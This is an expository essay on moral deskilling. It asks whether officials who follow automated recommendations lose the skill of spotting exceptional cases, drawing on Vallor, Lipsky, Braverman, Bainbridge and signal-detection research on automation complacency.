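# Moral deskilling: whether people lose the ability to recognise exceptional cases when machines decide

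## Discretion, exceptional cases and moral skill

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it because there are no longer occasions to practise. Some welfare offices, courts, hospitals and armies give their staff software that recommends what to do about a particular person, but leave them the formal power to disagree. Staff who nearly always follow the recommendations get little practice at judging cases themselves, and the worry is that after some years they may no longer be able to tell which cases the software has got wrong. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines the term in much this way. The idea goes back to Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), which took its vocabulary from an older debate about factory work.

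In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer receives a proposal from the claims system to stop a payment because the claimant did not return a review form by the 14th. The facts in the proposal are correct, but the file also holds a hospital letter, scanned in under "correspondence", which shows that the claimant was in hospital from the 9th to the 23rd. The regulations let an officer accept a late form for "good cause" but don't define the term. She can confirm the proposal with one click, or she can keep the payment going and write a note to explain why.

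The officer has discretion, which is the authority to decide a case on its merits where the rules leave room or permit an exception. And this is an exceptional case: one in which the usual rule or recommendation gives a result that its own purpose, or fairness, speaks against. The agency stops payments so that claimants have a reason to send their forms back on time. A person on a hospital ward can't respond to that reason. (Hardship alone doesn't make a case exceptional. A claimant who simply forgot the form may suffer just as much when the money stops, and the rule exists for people who forget forms.)

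The officer needs moral skill here, the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a case, weigh it and judge what to do. She can fail at one part of this while managing the rest. To notice that the case is unusual, she has to open the correspondence and connect the dates in the letter with the deadline. She then has to weigh whether a stay that began on the 9th excuses missing the deadline for a form the agency sent five weeks earlier, and whether it matters that this claimant has missed deadlines before. Finally, she has to act on her answer, and perhaps defend it to a supervisor who wants to know why she departs from the system more often than her colleagues do. The agency's records show the same entry for an officer who never opens the letter, one who reads it but dismisses it, and one who thinks the stoppage unfair but confirms it anyway.

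### Why officials have discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) explained why agencies find it so hard to take choices away from teachers, police officers, judges, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually get.

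Part of Lipsky's explanation for discretion is that rules can't cover every case. Police officers can't carry instructions for every hostile encounter, and writing more rules doesn't obviously help. Most welfare departments, he wrote, had encyclopaedic regulations that changed constantly, and when rules are that bulky and contradictory, staff can only enforce them selectively, which is itself a use of discretion. He also thought that the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances, which a fixed format can't do. Uniform sentences might make courts less unequal, but people also want a judge to consider the circumstances of the particular offence. Finally, he argued that discretion makes the welfare state look legitimate, because it keeps up the workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the person across the desk can help them. This last reason concerns the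 standing of the state more than the quality of its decisions, so it would hold even if the officers decided badly.

*When the State Meets the Street*, a later book by the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, goes further. According to the account of it on Rorotoko, a website about new books, working out how conflicting demands apply to a specific case is a normative task that is part of carrying out any policy. If so, the officer with the hospital letter is deciding how much a missed deadline should count against a good excuse, and somebody would have to decide that even if the rules were better drafted.

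Discretion disadvantages claimants who are assigned a stricter officer. If one officer accepts the letter and another would not, two people with the same facts get different results. Lipsky's starkest example is the prison guards who filed reports against inmates for "silent insolence", which can mean just a dirty look. He also described a milder favouritism, in which public defenders who can't take every case to trial choose a few, and teachers take special satisfaction in the pupils they do have time for. Lipsky argued that the benefits go mostly to the worker and the chosen client, and that the choice isn't open to public judgment.

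He also gives a reason for caution about what machines could be eroding. Officials are supposed to respond to individuals, but in practice they get through their caseloads with routines and stereotypes because they lack the time and resources to do otherwise. He built his theory on observation of American agencies and didn't measure how often an official in 1975 read the letter in the file. But an officer with four hundred claims and no software may well have stopped the payment on sight too, so any claim that automation has made her lose a skill needs some evidence that she was using it before.

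According to Lipsky, reformers sometimes limit discretion and sometimes restore it. Some health planners devised a programmed format so that untrained ambulance dispatchers could identify emergencies, while others wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with health professionals who would be more sensitive to patients' problems. In 1980 he wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Social work scholars have since disagreed about how much discretion front-line workers still have. Evans and Harris took up that dispute in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, and their title shows that they thought the loss of discretion had been overstated.

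### Noticing as a skill

The officer can't weigh a letter she hasn't seen. Green makes the general point that people can't solve an ethical issue they haven't noticed. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, illustrate it with a drowning child, whom a passer-by can save only after noticing that she needs saving. They go on to argue that directing one's attention well is a moral skill. Their subject is the recommender systems that choose what people see online, so applying their argument to a welfare office extends it, though by a fairly small step.

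The argument relies on a comparison with bicycle repair. A mechanic gets better by practising against standards (the bike should ride swiftly, safely and comfortably), and she becomes good at the particular things her tools allow. A professional will be skilled with a specialised chain breaker but probably not with the hammer and punch that some amateurs use. Practice also changes what she perceives, so that she notices worn gear teeth that are likely to make the chain skip, where a novice sees interlocking metal parts.

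On their view, attention to people develops in the same way. A child may stare at a person in a wheelchair, while a morally skilled adult notices what the person needs and doesn't reduce them to the wheelchair. The adult learned this from feedback, by being told not to stare and by seeing over the years whether people looked grateful or annoyed at the way she looked at them. In the benefits office, an experienced officer might see how the admission date and the deadline are connected, while a newcomer sees a letter and a form as separate documents.

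Schuster and Lazar distinguish several things that attention can get right or wrong: what a person attends to, how much, in what way, and for what reasons. The reasons matter even when a person attends to the right thing. Suppose the claims system flags hospital letters, and the officer reads correspondence only when a flag appears. She reads the hospital letter, and the claimant keeps her money. But the next claimant missed the deadline because of a house fire, which the system doesn't flag, so the officer misses it. The paper gives a parallel case of a person who pays attention to a depressed friend only while the friend's posts keep appearing in the feed.

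The bicycle comparison is weakest on feedback. A mechanic who adjusts the gears badly hears the chain rub, but an officer who wrongly stops a payment may never find out unless the claimant complains. Schuster and Lazar accept that standards for attention may be more contentious and harder to measure than those for bikes, but they think the difference is one of degree, since speed or comfort also means different things for a cargo bike and a racing bike. That seems right for noticing the hospital letter, which nearly everyone would agree deserves a look. It is less clearly right for deciding how much weight to give it, because two conscientious officers could practise for twenty years and still disagree.

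Philosophers also disagree about what "moral skill" means. Some use it as another name for virtue, others think virtue requires it and something more, and a few doubt that people can acquire it at all. Schuster and Lazar don't take a side, and claim only that attention has standards, needs practice and is shaped by tools. They accept that such a skill may depend heavily on its setting, so an officer who notices what matters in sickness claims might miss much of it in housing claims.

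### Where "deskilling" comes from

The vocabulary of deskilling comes from a debate about factory work that began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman had been a coppersmith and pipefitter before he became a publisher. John Bellamy Foster notes in his introduction to the 1998 edition that Braverman never used the word "deskilling" and wrote of "the destruction of craftsmanship" instead.

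Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", is the book's central figure. In 1880 he began experiments on metal cutting that lasted twenty-six years. A machinist at a lathe had to set a dozen variables, such as the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and the speed of the machine, and relied on experience to do so. Taylor recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, reduced the results to a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and required his machinists to work from the resulting instructions. When the instructions arrived, the machinists presumably still knew how deep to cut, but they no longer made that decision.

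Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which managers plan the work and workers carry it out. As he read Taylor, the purpose was to control the work by controlling the decisions people make while doing it, and to make labour cheaper, because an employer need not pay for judgment that the job no longer uses. So workers lost control first, and then lost ability as they carried out instructions whose reasoning they never saw. Adam Smith had described this loss of ability two centuries earlier, writing that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to exert his understanding and so loses the habit.

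None of this requires sophisticated machines. Braverman thought that employers degraded work through the way they organised labour, and he regarded even the assembly line as crude hand work with a device for hauling the product past the worker. An agency could degrade its benefits officers' work in the same way, whatever the quality of its software, with a memo that requires them to confirm every proposal unless a supervisor approves an exception.

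Critics say that Braverman neglected the new skills that new technology calls for, and that employers can also make money by giving workers more autonomy. Foster replies that Braverman claimed that skill polarises, with managers and engineers gaining command of the process as the mass of workers lose it, and never that the average level of skill falls. Something similar could happen in a welfare agency if the people who configure the system decide once, for every claimant, what counts as good cause. They would still exercise moral judgment about hospital stays, but without seeing the letters.

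### Lost, never acquired or unused

Suppose that an agency finds its officers no longer pick out exceptional cases. At least three different things could have happened to them.

An officer who read letters for fifteen years before the system arrived may since have lost the skill of recognising exceptional cases. Schuster and Lazar compare this to a driver who has become bad at driving a manual after years of using an automatic. Such a driver may fail to engage the low gear when hauling a heavy load up a mountain, and wreck the engine.

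An officer who joined last spring, when the system was already making the proposals, may never have acquired the skill. Charles Ess, writing for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, calls this "no-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, because the opportunity to learn disappears. Braverman saw it in factories, where recruits from the farms entered jobs that employers had already simplified and took the arrangement as given. He added that over several generations the standard for what counts as skill also falls, which makes the change hard to see from inside. No-skilling can also happen without machines. Lipsky asked why, in some city schools, only the Spanish teachers and those of Hispanic background should deal with Spanish-speaking pupils, when this relieved all the other teachers of having to learn the language.

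Or the officer may still have the skill but not be free to use it. She sees the letter and thinks the stoppage is wrong, but confirms it anyway because the agency has withdrawn her authority or makes her fight for every exception. Lipsky wrote of teachers who, under hopeless conditions, give up on helping children to read, and he insisted that their capacity to teach "remains intact". Taylor's machinists were in the same position on the first day of the instructions, when they still had their skill but were no longer free to use it.

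Each of these needs a different remedy. An officer who has the skill but doesn't use it needs her authority back, and could then start making exceptions almost immediately. An officer who has lost the skill needs practice. A newcomer who never had it needs to learn from people who do, and they are getting closer to retirement.

An office can also get worse at exceptional cases because skilled officers leave. Lipsky observed that idealistic recruits quit when they can't do the work as they had hoped, which leaves public agencies with the staff least bothered by the gap between what they should do and what they do. If officers only confirm a machine's proposals instead of judging claims themselves, those who were best at judging may be the first to leave. Comparing the office before and after would then show a drop in skill even if no individual officer had become less skilled.

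## The argument that delegation erodes moral judgment

The argument that delegation erodes moral judgment began with soldiers. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), written for a NATO conference on cyber conflict, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor asked what would happen to an army's moral abilities if machines chose its targets. Her 2015 paper extended the argument to new media and social robots. Both are philosophical papers that describe how people could lose moral skill, and neither measures whether anyone has.

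### How practice forms virtue

Vallor works in the tradition of virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a person's character good and goes back to Plato and Aristotle. She defines a virtue as a state of character that a person acquires by habit and that reliably leads them to act well. In her example, a person learning honesty starts by copying someone who is already honest. After enough practice, the learner sees for herself why telling the truth is good, and it becomes easier. She also gets better at it, because she learns whom to tell, when, how and how much.

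Aristotle used the term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to perceive what a particular situation demands and adapt to it quickly. Good intentions can't replace this ability. A benefits officer needs it to decide whether a hospital letter in a claimant's file counts as "good cause" under the regulations.

Aristotle held that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm character. Moral skill is the practical knowledge in the first condition, and Vallor concludes that it is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. An officer who can always tell when a stoppage is unfair, but speaks up only when an auditor is present, has the skill without the virtue. Another officer may care a great deal about claimants but never notice the letter, and so fail to help this claimant. If automation took away the skill, people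 would therefore lose the virtue too, even if they still meant well.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that Aristotle's list justifies treating skill as a separate foundation for virtue. He adds that this makes little difference to the deskilling argument, because Aristotle thought people acquire both skills and virtues through habit.

### Why soldiers would need real cases

Vallor doesn't think that war is virtuous. She thinks that courage, honour and compassion in soldiers separate military force from criminal or mercenary violence, and allow soldiers to come home as members of the same moral community. Where armies abandoned such ideals, as in Rwanda and Srebrenica, she sees a shallow peace that distrust can poison for generations. (These examples show what happens when restraint collapses. Automation had nothing to do with either.)

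Vallor made the claim about learning most strongly in her 2015 paper. In a passage that Hovd quotes, she wrote that military virtues "cannot be acquired in the classroom, or even in a simulator", because only in war are situations so unstable and the moral consequences lifelong. Two years earlier she had been more cautious, calling it "highly questionable" whether simulations could have the richness and moral gravity that produce real virtue.

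The strong form of the argument is hard to accept. Most soldiers in a peacetime army see little combat, so they would have little military virtue to lose, and Hovd objects that soldiers bring ordinary morality with them to war. The argument also seems weaker away from the battlefield. A combat simulator leaves out the fear and the real deaths, whereas a closed benefits file contains nearly everything the officer saw when it was open. An officer practising on old files would mainly miss the knowledge that somebody's rent depends on her answer.

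People learning moral judgment also need someone to copy. Vallor argues that machines can't fill that role, because their response times and cognitive architecture are too unlike ours. A recruit to an army of autonomous weapons might then have neither practice in moral judgment nor anyone to copy. *Lethal autonomous weapons and the rise of violence without moral restraints* (2026) restates this as a worry that soldiers will slack off over a long period and military virtues will survive with little substance.

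### Why a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem

Armies can answer that a person will still be "on the loop", watching the system and able to veto what it does. In 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted a policy to preserve human control. Vallor gives practical reasons to doubt that a veto provides much control. Some systems already left the operator only a fraction of a second to veto an action. One operator might have to watch dozens or hundreds of drones, with less room for discretion than an air traffic controller. People also show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

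Cutting a welfare officer's caseload so that she has an hour for each file would help, but she would still need the expertise to judge when a machine's decision is wrong. Vallor gives the example of a cyber defence system that detects an intrusion into a government network, identifies the computer it came from and needs a supervisor's approval to strike back. The supervisor has to decide whether the counterattack would be proportionate and whether it would hit the right party. Vallor argues that people become fit to overrule such a decision only by making many like it, with the chance to learn from their mistakes and from experts' corrections. Once machines have made these decisions for a generation, nobody will have had that practice.

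People may be able to supervise work they can't do themselves. Restaurant critics, for example, judge dishes they couldn't cook, drawing on their experience of eating many others. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert, the "AI orchestrator", who checks the quality of work that they may not be able to do. But Rousse and Scapini don't regard the role as secure, because people have historically formed the judgment it needs in entry-level work, which AI appears to be eroding.

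In moral cases, judging and doing are nearly the same. To check the machine's output on whether the agency should stop this payment, the officer has to work out the answer herself. If she does that properly for every file, she gets the practice that Vallor says she will lose. Supervision would erode her skill only if she defers, meaning that she follows the machine's output without judging the case independently. Much of the argument therefore depends on how often supervisors defer.

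### The argument in five steps

Vallor doesn't number her premises, but her argument comes down to this:

1. People form and keep moral skill by handling real cases.
2. Delegation to a machine removes those cases.
3. The skill then fades in people who had it, and never forms in beginners.
4. The people who remain must still catch the machine's mistakes.
5. So they fail when they are needed.

Philosophers can question whether moral skill depends on experience. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, Humanising Machine Intelligence's plan for a research project under Seth Lazar and Claire Benn at the Australian National University, raises the possibility that people can acquire skill in moral judgment purely intellectually. Lazar and Benn expected to argue against this, because anyone judging a case needs to be sensitive to its morally relevant features and is unlikely to become so without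 experience. Vallor likewise thinks that ethics textbooks and legal briefs don't by themselves make anyone act skilfully. But arguing with a colleague for an afternoon about what counts as good cause might teach the officer as much about weighing excuses as working through another hundred files.

Delegation also removes cases unevenly. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), AI agents are likely to take over most simple, routine work, leaving people only the complex edge cases and critical failures. Handling only these may be poor practice for recognising exceptional cases. Humanising Machine Intelligence argues that people become expert at hard cases by working through easy ones, a point that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An officer who has handled a thousand ordinary late forms knows what an ordinary excuse looks like. The arrangement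 also relies on the machine to pick out the difficult cases, but the case with the hospital letter came up as a routine proposal to stop a payment.

People could lose moral skill even if they handled as many cases as before. Humanising Machine Intelligence points out that people tend to defer to automated systems and that many of these systems give verdicts without reasons. If an AI replaced a high court and ruled for one side or the other without giving reasons, lawyers would study how to predict its rulings and would get worse at thinking through the reasons for a judgment. Benefits officers could lose the same skill if they learned which proposals the system tends to make but not why.

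### What Vallor concedes

Vallor says that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on the context of use. She notes that academics had largely stopped talking about deskilling because computers seemed to raise skills as often as they lowered them, for instance by freeing office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She also accepts that an army can dull moral judgment without machines, by using legalistic templates and decision trees.

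Vallor argues that catastrophe becomes much more likely if no one in the chain of command has moral expertise, though her argument does not require every officer to be wise. A critic might ask how much moral skill soldiers have to lose, since they have always made snap decisions under terrible conditions. Vallor replies that moral expertise is what lets a person see the right action quickly, without laborious calculation.

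Technology could also increase moral skill. Vallor suggests systems that alert soldiers to morally important features of the battlefield, or show them how well their habits of decision match the norms of their profession. She would allow automation where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and keep other decisions for people so that they can practise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that people who reflect on their own character could lose technical skills and gain humanistic ones. But it also argues that decision-makers have good reason to delegate first to whichever system frees up the most judgment, so the same narrow skill may go unpractised every time, and it offers no surefire remedy. Vallor's later paper, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, sounds less hopeful than her earlier work. It warns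 that although automation eventually created new fields for human expertise in the past, it may stop doing so.

There is still little direct evidence on whether delegation erodes moral judgment. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral and ethical deskilling, thirteen years after Vallor's first paper on the subject.

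### Ferdman's structural version

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*), thinks it unrealistic to rely on individual resolve, such as that of an officer who reads Vallor and decides to open every letter from now on. People would have to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Carl Mitcham, who resist by willpower what everything around them encourages.

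Avigail Ferdman's central concept is the capacity-hostile environment. Every environment has affordances, the actions it makes possible and encourages. A library encourages people to read, and a smartphone encourages them to swipe and scroll. An environment is capacity-hostile when it encourages few activities that exercise human capacities, by which Ferdman means very general abilities such as reasoning, caring for others, creating and making an effort of will. The problem is worst when it is so systematic and lasting that it discourages people from exercising these capacities elsewhere.

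The benefits office fits this description fairly well. The officer is free to write the note that keeps a payment going, but she has four hundred claims to get through, and the software's design encourages her to confirm every proposal with a click. An agency that blamed her for lacking character would be ignoring the effect of that design.

Ferdman also explains how the loss could reinforce itself. People acquire a capacity slowly, through practice and failure, and usually with a mentor who teaches them how to do it and why it is worth doing well. Someone who develops it only shallowly never learns to value mastery, so she has little reason to seek it. When enough people are like that, newcomers can find neither a mentor nor a group that cares about mastery. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) describes a related problem among people who use decision aids. If they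 all see their cases mainly through the same tool, which can represent a situation only incompletely, the loss of ethical skill is collective, and one user can't make up for what she misses by asking a colleague.

On this view, society as well as the individual has a duty to prevent deskilling. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) finds the same idea in Aristotle, Kant, Mill and the philosopher Motsamai Molefe, who held that people have a duty to develop their faculties and that the community must create the conditions for it.

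Ferdman's version is harder to test than Vallor's because she worries most about the cumulative effect of automating many everyday activities at once. She allows that some automation, such as the washing machine, merely frees people from drudgery. Her extended example is the AI personal assistant. She accepts that a person can use one as a sounding board without harm if they exercise their capacities in other activities, but thinks that someone who hands over most of their planning turns from a "plan-former" into a "plan-follower". A study of one welfare office could find that its officers had lost skill without showing that their environment as a whole was hostile, because they might be getting plenty of practice at home.

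### If the machine decides better

If machines make fewer moral mistakes than the people they replace, moral skill in those decisions might seem as dispensable as skill with a hand loom. Rao, in *'Deskilling'*, quotes advice from The Atlantic to "resist the tug of sentimentality" when hard-won abilities become obsolete. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects that robots could one day apply force without anger, vengeance or fear. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues against a ban on such weapons, though it does not endorse their use all things considered.

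One instrumental answer is that someone must supervise the machine and correct it. A system that is better on average still makes mistakes, and they may be concentrated in novel cases, where a skilled person can reason by analogy. Humanising Machine Intelligence adds that even a system that never fails will reproduce the values in its training data, while people go on changing their minds about what counts as good cause. Somebody has to notice when the system is out of date. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also warns of a future in which people can delegate but can't accurately judge the outcome. In that future, nobody could check whether the machine decides better.

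But the case for human correction gets weaker as the machine improves. Imagine an agency whose system makes 10,000 proposals a year, of which 200 are wrong. Its officers catch half of the wrong ones, and they also overturn 1 per cent of the right ones. They fix 100 mistakes and make 98 new ones. Now suppose that the agency buys a better system, which makes only 50 wrong proposals, and that the officers are exactly as skilled as before. They fix 25 mistakes and make about 100. The agency would do better without them, unless the average mistake they fix is at least four times as serious as the average mistake they make. (It could be. Leaving a hospital patient without money is a good deal worse than paying someone who forgot a form.)

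The instrumental answer also justifies less than Vallor wants. An agency needs only enough skilled people to supervise the system, and a small panel that audits a sample of claims might be enough, while everyone else simply approves the system's recommendations. Humanising Machine Intelligence itself says that a society can maintain its collective moral competence without people making every morally loaded decision.

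One argument is that moral ability is worth having for its own sake, whatever machines can do. Vallor compares it with craft. People regret the decline of handicraft even when factories make comparable objects, because they think it good that humans can make beautiful and useful things. She thinks moral skill has far more intrinsic value than craft skill, so an army would lose something by handing lethal decisions to machines even if civilians suffered no additional direct harm. Ferdman reaches a similar view from developmental perfectionism, the theory that people flourish by developing and exercising their capacities. She borrows an example from other perfectionist philosophers, in which the value of standing on the summit of Everest comes from having climbed it, so a person who arrives by helicopter doesn't get it.

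The problem with keeping people in practice is that their mistakes can harm others. A potter who insists on making her own bowls risks making some ugly ones, but an officer who insists on making her own decisions when a machine makes better ones risks somebody's rent, and a soldier risks lives. Vallor accepts that any moral assessment of autonomous weapons would have to count a fall in civilian casualties, and says only that it can't be the sole consideration. She doesn't say how many casualties would be acceptable to preserve the skill, and any number above zero would be hard to justify to the victims' families.

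It is also unclear why people need to exercise moral ability in this particular job. Ferdman thinks that losing a specialised skill such as basket-weaving may be harmless, but that losing a core human capacity is always worrying. Judging late benefit forms looks like a specialised skill that draws on a core capacity. An officer who stops doing it may still exercise moral judgment with her children and neighbours. If so, the value of her moral ability gives the agency little reason to keep her deciding claims.

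Humanising Machine Intelligence mentions another non-instrumental reason, in the spirit of Kant: perhaps part of respecting people is using moral skill to deliberate about actions that seriously affect them. The officer's judgment would then be something the agency owes the claimant, so claimants would no longer be disadvantaged for the sake of the officer's self-improvement. This would also explain why she has to use her skill on this claim, and not just at home. But a claimant could reasonably prefer a correct answer from a machine to a thoughtful mistake by a person. And an officer who confirms the proposal without opening the file hasn't deliberated about the claimant, however capable she is of it.

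## Telling deference from lost skill

An officer who confirms almost every proposal may be deferring to the system, or she may have lost the ability to tell which proposals are wrong. The remedies differ, but the agency's records don't show which is happening. Research on people who supervise machines helps distinguish the two, although most of it comes from control rooms, flight simulators and laboratory search tasks.

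### Why watching a machine is poor practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising an automated plant can be harder than running it by hand. She wrote that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

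Operators who control a process by hand keep a picture of it in their heads, made up of predictions and decisions that they will need later. This picture takes time to build, so operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over. Someone who only watches the automatic system doesn't have this picture when an alarm sounds.

People are also bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A classic way to make operators look at the display is to require them to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a benefits officer who must tick a box to certify that she has read a file can tick it without reading the file.

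Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more into account, the operator can't follow each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The benefits officer's task is easier in one respect, because the claims system applied a simple rule about a date. If she opens the file, she can read a hospital letter that the rule ignores.

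Bainbridge expected skill to fade as well. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", and has to take over at the moment when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than average. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. (Some operators seem to have resisted. At one plant, they turned off the automatic control at night unless a manager was there to watch them.)

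An operator who misses a fault may have stopped watching, or may have watched without understanding what she saw. Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's studies and didn't estimate how common each failure is.

### Skilled people who stop checking

In some experiments, people missed faults that they were able to see. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put forty people through four half-hour sessions of a desktop flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the program missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, those whose program had constant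 reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed. When monitoring was their only task, people were very good at noticing malfunctions, however reliable the program was.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described what appears to be one of these experiments in more detail. Twenty-four adults watched four gauges, on which sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The constant program caught either fourteen or nine of them. When it missed one, a pointer drifted off centre while a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. After the fourth block, people with the alternating program caught more than 80 per cent of these missed faults, but the detection rate stayed low among those with the constant program.

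Both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they did the monitoring by hand. People don't lose the ability to notice a moving pointer in twenty minutes, so this looks like deference. Lack of practice doesn't explain it well either. Participants whose program caught only nine faults had seven left to find in every block, which is more than the alternating group had on average, and they still did no better than participants who had two. (With so few people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.)

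The experimenters switched the program off for the last twenty minutes. The people who had worked with the constant program improved, but still did worse than the others. An agency that turned off its claims system for an afternoon to test its officers might also underrate them at first, because they would need time to get back into the habit of checking.

Experts defer to machines too. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs in both novices and experts, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also found that automation bias affects both groups, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People with this bias follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. An office where everybody defers may therefore still have highly skilled staff.

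### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case from how much evidence she needs before acting. Suppose every file gives the officer some impression of how unusual it is. Exceptional files usually give a stronger impression than ordinary ones, but both vary, so some ordinary files will seem more unusual to her than some exceptional ones. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of file make on her. Her criterion, c, is how strong an impression has to be before she calls a file exceptional.

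An auditor who knows the right answers can calculate both from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of exceptional cases that the officer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of ordinary cases that she wrongly treats as exceptional. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. For simplicity, the formulas assume that the officer's impressions of both kinds of file follow normal curves of equal width.

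An officer who catches 80 per cent of exceptional cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12. A second officer catches 50 per cent and wrongly flags 1.7 per cent, so her d′ is 0 + 2.12, the same as the first officer's. She can tell the cases apart equally well, but she wants more evidence before she departs from the machine's proposal, so her c is 1.06 instead of 0.22. A third officer also catches 50 per cent but wrongly flags 10 per cent, so her d′ is only 1.28. If the second and third officers both used to perform like the first, the second now defers more and the third has lost skill, although both miss half of the exceptional cases.

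(The third officer's c is 0.64, although she flags just as many ordinary files as the first. The formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two kinds of file, and that midpoint moves when exceptional files come to look more ordinary to her.)

An officer may also defer by confirming files without reading them. Suppose a fourth officer judges half of her files as well as the first officer would and confirms the other half unread. Overall, she catches 40 per cent of the exceptional cases and flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, which gives a d′ of 1.39. By this measure she seems to have lost nearly as much skill as the third officer, although she has lost none.

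The following table compares the four officers. Its last column assumes that 20 files in every 1,000 are exceptional.

| Officer | Exceptional cases caught | Ordinary cases flagged | d′ | c | Exceptions made per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: skilled, checks everything | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 114 |
| Second: wants more evidence | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 1.06 | 27 |
| Third: has lost skill | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 108 |
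| Fourth: reads half the files | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 57 |

A manager who looked only at the number of exceptions would worry about the second officer, who makes far fewer mistakes than even the first, and probably not notice anything wrong with the third. In 1,000 files, the second officer misses 10 exceptional cases and wrongly flags 17 ordinary ones, while the first misses 4 and wrongly flags 98. The first officer's approach is better only if missing an exceptional case is more than about thirteen times as bad as wrongly flagging an ordinary one. So a shift towards deference can be an improvement, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is.

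To tell the third officer from the fourth, the agency would have to give them files without the machine's proposal and enough time to read them. The fourth officer should then catch about 80 per cent of the exceptional cases again, while the third should still miss half. The agency would also need to know the right answers, which are harder to establish for "good cause" than for a gauge reading. If two senior officers disagree about whether a house fire excuses a late form, they will also disagree about whether a junior officer who rejected the excuse missed an exceptional case.

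### Rare cases

Exceptional cases are uncommon, and people miss uncommon things even without a machine to rely on. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. The searchers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

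Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport security staff also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a similar result for breast screening, from a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. Participants missed 30 per cent of the cancers when they appeared in ordinary clinical work, but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. The 30 per cent therefore doesn't show that participants were unable to recognise the cancers they missed.

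How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a benefits officer might reliably notice the hospital letters that arrive every week but tend to miss a rare letter from the fire service.

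Rarity seems to affect detection mainly by shifting people's criterion, which is how readily they report a target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared and found that people's criterion changed but their sensitivity (d′) did not. They also concluded that rarity affects how soon people give up looking. So if an agency buys a better system and wrong proposals fall from 200 in 10,000 to 50, its officers may start to miss a larger share of them without having become less skilled.

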